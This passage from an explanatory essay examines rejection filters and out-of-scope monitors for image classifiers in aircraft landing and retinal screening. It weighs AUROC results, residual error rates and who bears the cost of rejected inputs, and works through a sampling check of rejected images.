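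Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026) write in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* that the guidance identifies three things to monitor during operation: the model's input, its output and its internal representation of the situation. They consider the third the least developed and propose a monitor for it.

The method breaks the internal features of a runway-finding network into 512 recurring patterns. Some respond to the runway, such as its edges and markings, and others to style, such as haze or the colours of a particular image source. The method separates the two kinds by checking which patterns behave consistently across four image sources. A small classifier then uses 34 of the patterns to assess whether the network has detected enough of the features required to locate the runway. If it hasn't, the system discards the network's answer.

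This monitor reached an AUROC of 0.96 on an artificial data set, which is promising for detection but doesn't show how much more accurate the accepted answers would be or how many correct ones the monitor would discard. Valentin and colleagues also call it an "out-of-model-scope" monitor, but they define scope by whether the network recognises relevant features, whereas Dario and colleagues define it by whether the answer is correct.

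Aviation has little room for errors that pass the filter. For large aircraft, the industry aims for no more than one catastrophic failure condition per billion flight hours. An error of more than two pixels in locating the runway can put the estimated position off by hundreds of metres. With all three of Dario and colleagues' monitors running, the network still made errors that the monitors missed on 10.5% of all the ordinary test images. An error on one image need not cause an accident, because other instruments and later images can correct it, but this error rate is still very far from what the industry's target would require.

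### Who pays for a rejection

Dario and colleagues did not test what an aircraft would do after the filter rejected an input. It would probably rely on other instruments, with almost no drawback; hand control to the pilot, adding work at a difficult moment; or abandon the approach, causing a delay and using more fuel.

| Setting | What happens to a rejected input | Who bears most of the cost |
|---|---|---|
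| Thai clinics, first rule | referral to a specialist elsewhere | patient |
| Thai clinics, revised rule | specialist reviews the photograph | specialist |
| Chinese clinics | staff take another photograph | clinic staff and patient |
| Chemical safety | laboratory test | company |
| Landing an aircraft | other instruments, pilot or aborted approach | crew, airline and passengers |

The harm from rejecting pictures also depends on whether rejections come singly or together. A landing system receives a stream of pictures, so losing one matters little if the next passes the filter. But fog affects every picture in an approach, and may affect every aircraft at the airport. The filter would then leave all the work to the pilots at once, when they find it hardest to see the runway themselves. The test treated each picture separately, so it could not measure the effect of rejecting many together.

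A clinic has a similar problem when a lamp fails or a new member of staff takes poor photographs, because a specialist who normally reviews ten refused images a day might receive fifty. England's national programme screened 2.2 million people in 2017 to 2018, so each percentage point of rejections would mean 22,000 people a year who needed another photograph or a human reader.

### Evidence from working systems and from benchmarks

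Test images could not have revealed that a patient whose photograph was rejected had no car, or that a retake would hold up people who had been waiting since six in the morning. Observation also showed that some nurses responded to the filter by editing refused photographs to get them accepted. Brightening a dark image might get it past a quality check without restoring the details that the classifier needs, so the filter's performance on unedited test images would no longer apply.

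A benchmark, by contrast, has a correct label for every image, including the rejected ones, so researchers can tell that two of the landing monitors did little better than random rejection. They can also run ten filters at a hundred thresholds on the same images, whereas clinic staff see the results of only one filter at one threshold. The Thai nurses' frustration would have been just as clear if the filter had been rejecting the right images, so observation alone could not show whether it was.

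An operator can get some of both kinds of evidence by running the classifier on rejected inputs, storing its answers without showing them to users, and comparing a random sample with an expert's answers. Retinal Physician describes a similar check in an evaluation of automated grading in England, where human graders would review a random 10% of the cases that the software had cleared. Checking a sample of refused images might take little extra work under the revised Thai rule, since specialists read those images anyway.

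Suppose the specialists check 100 rejected images and find that the classifier would have been wrong on 20. The true error rate among rejected images is then probably between 13% and 29%. The break-even point is the same rate, so the filter is worth using if a rejection is less than about 13% as bad as a misread eye, and not if it is more than 29% as bad. A rejection that takes a few minutes of a specialist's time might fall below that range, but one that makes a patient with healthy eyes lose a day's pay and travel a long way might not.
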